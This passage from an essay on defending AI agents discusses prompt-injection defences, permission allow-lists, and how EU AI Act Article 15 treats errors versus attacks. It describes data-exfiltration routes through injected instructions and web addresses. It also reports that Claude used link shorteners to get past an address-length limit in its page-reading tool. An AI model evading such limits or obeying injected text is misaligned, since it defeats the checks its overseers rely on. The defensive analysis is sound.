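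Some defences measurably reduce how many tasks an agent completes. CaMeL, a system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, plans from the user's request before reading any outside material, and tracks where each piece of data may go. On AgentDojo, a standard set of office tasks, it completed 77 per cent with a guarantee against certain injections, compared with 84 per cent for an agent without the defence. That is a fairly small loss for a guarantee, but the websites and tools in the test worked normally. An agent with a fixed plan may cope worse when a page has moved or a tool returns an error, because it can't freely change the plan in response to what it reads.

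No published benchmark seems to test language-model agents under every combination of the two conditions, as the test proposed for the hopper would. Such a benchmark would use working and broken websites, each with and without an adaptive attacker, and count both harmful workarounds and successful injections. The incident reports cover broken conditions without an attacker, and the system cards mostly cover attacks on a system that otherwise works.

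### What permission limits can guarantee

The guarantees from control tasks are hard to extend to language-model agents. The robust Bellman equation requires a nominal model and an uncertainty set, and nobody has either for the web. Methods for planning against an opponent require a list of the opponent's possible moves, but an attacker can write any text.

The proofs for the Atari agents relied on a small limit on how much each pixel could change, within which the right move stays the same. Text has no equivalent limit, because a useful agent has to react even to a tiny change such as adding "not" to a sentence. The safest policy at the bridge ignored the sensor, but an agent that does research on the web can't ignore what it reads. The region that Li and colleagues' robots could keep safe doesn't help either, because identifying it requires knowing what each action can lead to.

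What does carry over is the idea of restricting the actions. Suppose an ordinary program, outside the language model, checks every action against a list and refuses those not on it. If harm(π) is the harm that results when the agent follows policy π, then

harm(π) ≤ the most harm that any sequence of permitted actions can do

This holds for every policy π, whether the agent misread a page, exploited a loophole to finish its task or obeyed an injection. For example, an agent without access to the payroll can't leak it. The proof assumes that the checking program works and that the designer knows what the permitted actions can do, but it requires no uncertainty set or threat model for what the agent reads.

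Data theft shows that such a limit can be quite narrow. To steal data through an injection, an attacker needs an agent that has access to private data, reads material the attacker can write, and can send information out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, discussed a rule that stops Claude's page-reading tool from opening web addresses the model has made up. The rule blocks a common way of sending data out, because the model can't put private data into an address of its own.

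The rule had a gap, which another researcher, Ayush Paul, found and Willison (2026) described in July 2026. The tool would also open certain addresses that it found in the pages it read. The program followed its list correctly, but the list permitted more than its designers had realised. Claude used link-shortening services to get past a different limit in such a tool, a cap on the length of addresses, with no attacker involved. So checking a permission limit for gaps protects against failures both with and without an attacker, which few of the other defences do.

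Limits can't prevent harm through actions the agent is allowed to take. An agent that may submit forms can send a false tip to the police. The designer can require a person to approve each form, but people who approve dozens of requests a day stop reading them. The automatic check in Claude Code was meant to replace such requests. A classifier that judges each action is more flexible than a list, but as a learned model it can make mistakes, and an attacker can try to fool it. It may well lower the rate of harm, but it doesn't give a bound like the one above.

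One sensible approach is to use fixed limits for harm that nobody could accept, such as sending out medical records, and learned safeguards for the rest. Fixed limits make agents less useful, and the loss is greatest for agents that people want because they can do anything on a computer.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

European law also treats the two problems separately. Article 15 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. Its fourth paragraph requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and lists backups and fail-safe plans as possible solutions. The fifth paragraph requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to change a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. The attacks it lists include corrupted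 training data and inputs designed to make a model err. Prompt injection isn't named but fits the last description.

The article applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess people's credit. It would cover an agent sold to screen applicants, but not the same agent sold to book flights. The Act originally set start dates of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, partly because the technical standards were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. On that timetable, providers do not yet have to show that they comply.

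A company that sells an agent for screening job applicants might show, for the fourth paragraph, that the agent works through missing files, broken links and unusual CVs with few errors. This would not show how the agent handles an applicant who hides instructions in a CV, and a low average error rate would not be reassuring, because thousands of applicants can each try once. For the fifth paragraph, the company might hire people to attack the agent for a month with full knowledge of its defences. If they failed, that would be good evidence that the agent resists attacks when the system is working normally, but it would not show whether the agent starts looking for workarounds when the applicant database is down.

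Even with both sets of results, the company would not know what happens when an applicant's hidden instructions reach the agent during such a failure. Under Article 9 of the Act, providers must consider how their measures for different requirements interact, and a regulator could read that as covering this case. But neither Article 9 nor Article 15 specifies a test for it, so a provider could submit good evidence under each paragraph without testing the two conditions together.
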